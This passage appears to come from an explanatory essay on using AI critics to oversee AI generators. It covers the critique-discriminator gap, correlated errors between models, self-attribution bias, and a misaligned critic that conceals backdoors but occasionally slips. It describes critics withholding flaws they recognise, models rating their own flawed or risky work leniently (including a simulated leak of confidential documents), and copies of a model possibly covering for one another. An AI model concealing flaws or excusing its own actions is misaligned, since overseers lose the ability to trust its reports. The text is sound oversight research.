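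Both summaries answer the same question, so recognising that a question is hard doesn't improve the discriminator's score. The method also avoids a problem with plain accuracy, which is hard to compare across models because better generators produce fewer flawed answers.

### Where the gap appeared

The critique gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, the task with logical formulas described earlier. It was negative for addition and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about reading passages. As models grew, the gap stayed roughly constant on summaries. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but on RACE the trend was the opposite.

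A negative gap is more likely to arise because somebody checks the critiques than because a model can explain more flaws than it can recognise. Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, where the second digit should be 4. A critic that only suspects this error can report it, and the checker, here a program that has the right answer, will confirm it. The checker rejects wrong guesses. The discriminator has to give a verdict without that help. Saunders and colleagues expected this advantage to be small for large models, but they considered it a real benefit of having a person involved.

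A positive gap does not prove that the critic is withholding anything either. People can tell cats from dogs without being able to say why a particular cat is not a dog, and a model may likewise detect that a summary is flawed without being able to identify the flaw. It might also recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries usually contain flaws.

The measurement also used only one critique per summary. When a person saw eight critiques of each summary instead, the choices improved but still seemed worse than the discriminator's.

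In another test, the model had to pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was deliberately misleading. It used either its discriminator or the helpfulness score of its best critique. Generating more critiques made the second method more accurate, but its accuracy appeared to level off below the discriminator's. The same contractor had written both summaries in each pair, so recognising the contractor would not have helped.

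Nobody checked the critiques in this test, and a critique can score high on helpfulness without identifying a serious flaw. In one published sample, the model's highest-scoring critique of a summary was that "principals" should be "principles", which is correct but a poor reason to call a summary misleading. The discriminator's lead may therefore come partly from how the researchers scored critiques.

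The gap matters for training because a generator may be able to produce both good and bad answers while the critic cannot explain what is wrong with the bad ones. Reviewers would then approve some bad answers, and training would reward those answers. Using the discriminator instead may not solve this. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security weakness that nobody has discovered. People would label code containing it as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels would learn to classify such code as safe. A critic could still describe the weakness, and a person could verify the description.

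### What a discriminator misses

McAleese and colleagues looked for the critique gap in code. As discriminators, they used the models they had trained to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. To make these models as accurate as possible, they added good and bad code from many other sources to the training data. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time.

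If the discriminator's verdicts showed everything the model could recognise, critics should have caught few of these bugs. They may have caught more because writing a comment helped them work out what the code does. Critics can also list several problems, so some catches may have started as guesses. But a guess still had to describe the recorded bug, and doing that in half the cases would be difficult without some relevant knowledge.

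McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract the model's knowledge. They also found that discriminator scores did not predict critics' performance especially well. Both findings make the critique gap hard to interpret, because the gap is a difference between two success rates and doesn't show which flaws each method found.

Suppose a discriminator recognises 70 of 100 flaws and a critic names 65. The gap is only 5 points, but the model could have recognised at least 20 flaws that its critic did not report. This would happen if 15 of the flaws the critic named were among the 30 the discriminator missed, because the critic would then have named only 50 of the 70 the discriminator recognised.

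The 54% figure concerns cases where the critic succeeds and the discriminator fails. A search for withheld critiques would need the opposite cases, where the discriminator is confidently right and the critic does not report the bug. McAleese and colleagues did not report how common those were, and left further study of the gap to later work.

### Mistakes that models share

Even a critic with no reason to hide anything will miss a flaw if it shares the generator's blind spot. Using a critic from another developer may not solve this, because recent models often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

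In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers started from a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

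Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²) if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The second model is then also wrong on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

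Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

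*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much the same. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, although there were three possible wrong answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models related to the judge.

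*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than it looks, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes during training.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and none of it comes from written critiques. A critic might notice a mistake that it would have made itself, because checking a solution is often easier than producing one. Still, the results suggest that a second developer's model provides less independent scrutiny of honest mistakes than one might expect. It has another advantage for deliberate flaws, because it may not share the generator's unintended aims.

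### Going easy on their own work

A model can also recognise a flaw in one setting and overlook it in another. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The work appeared either in a new conversation, as material supplied by the user, or as something the model had just produced.

The models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared as their own. On code, they rated a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the model rated its code in a later turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. Ratings rose more for incorrect programs than for correct ones. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4 could leak confidential documents, it sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation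 but 0 when the leak was its own action.

The bias depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just generated the work. Telling a model outright that it had written the work had little effect, and giving models more room to reason did not consistently help. A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the critic start a new conversation. The critics in OpenAI's studies in effect did this, because they received a question and an answer to review.

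Developers who test a self-reviewing model on errors that people or other models planted may see little of this bias, and may then rely on the model to review work it has just written. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can make such reviewers look more reliable than they are.

Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished answer, and reported the results in *Self-Correction Bench*. The blind spot is the proportion by which the success rate falls when the error is the model's own:

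$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate, error in the model's answer}}{\text{success rate, error in the user's message}}$$

Tsui measured models' blind spot, the percentage by which their correction rate falls when an error is in their own answer rather than in the user's message. A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 openly available models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training, because ordinary collections of training examples rarely show a model correcting itself. The 14 models were not trained to reason at length, and models with that training seem to have less trouble.

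The results were much worse for natural mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model can therefore catch some of the errors it overlooks in a new conversation, but it may lack the knowledge to recognise most of its natural mistakes. The planted errors were often simple, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

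A hidden aim isn't needed to explain why these models judged themselves leniently. Khullar and colleagues mention earlier work on whether copies of a model might deliberately cover for one another, but they think this is unlikely to be the cause of the effect they found. A developer who finds that a critic recognises flaws without reporting them should therefore look for ordinary explanations as well as deception.

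### If the critic is misaligned but sometimes slips

The earlier argument that critiques can work even with misaligned models allows for the worst explanation, in which the critic recognises a backdoor and tries to conceal it. The argument relies on a model occasionally slipping, and it matters which model slips.

Suppose the generator puts a backdoor in 99% of its programs for some difficult task and accidentally leaves it out of the other 1%. This slip is of little use to reviewers, because they cannot tell which programs are safe.

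A slip by the critic is much more useful. If 1% of its critiques explain the backdoor and these slips are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 critiques will explain it.

Reviewers can check each critique's explanation against the program, so they do not need to know in advance which critique is honest. One good explanation of a flaw is enough to reject the program.

Checking 300 critiques at five minutes each would take 25 hours, although developers might be able to train another model on the results so that people did not have to repeat this for every program. Reviewers would also have to reject nearly every false explanation. If each sound program received 300 of them, accepting even about one in 10,000 would lead reviewers to wrongly reject about 3% of sound programs.

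The method fails if the critic never slips, if people cannot follow the explanation, or if there are too many convincing false ones.

There is some reason to expect slips from current language models, since they choose their words partly at random and training usually penalises an occasional slip only lightly. That may remain true of larger models. But a critic that can reread its drafts and discard some before anyone sees them has more control over what reaches the reviewer. Developers who want to benefit from slips should therefore keep everything the critic writes, including the drafts, and let reviewers read it.
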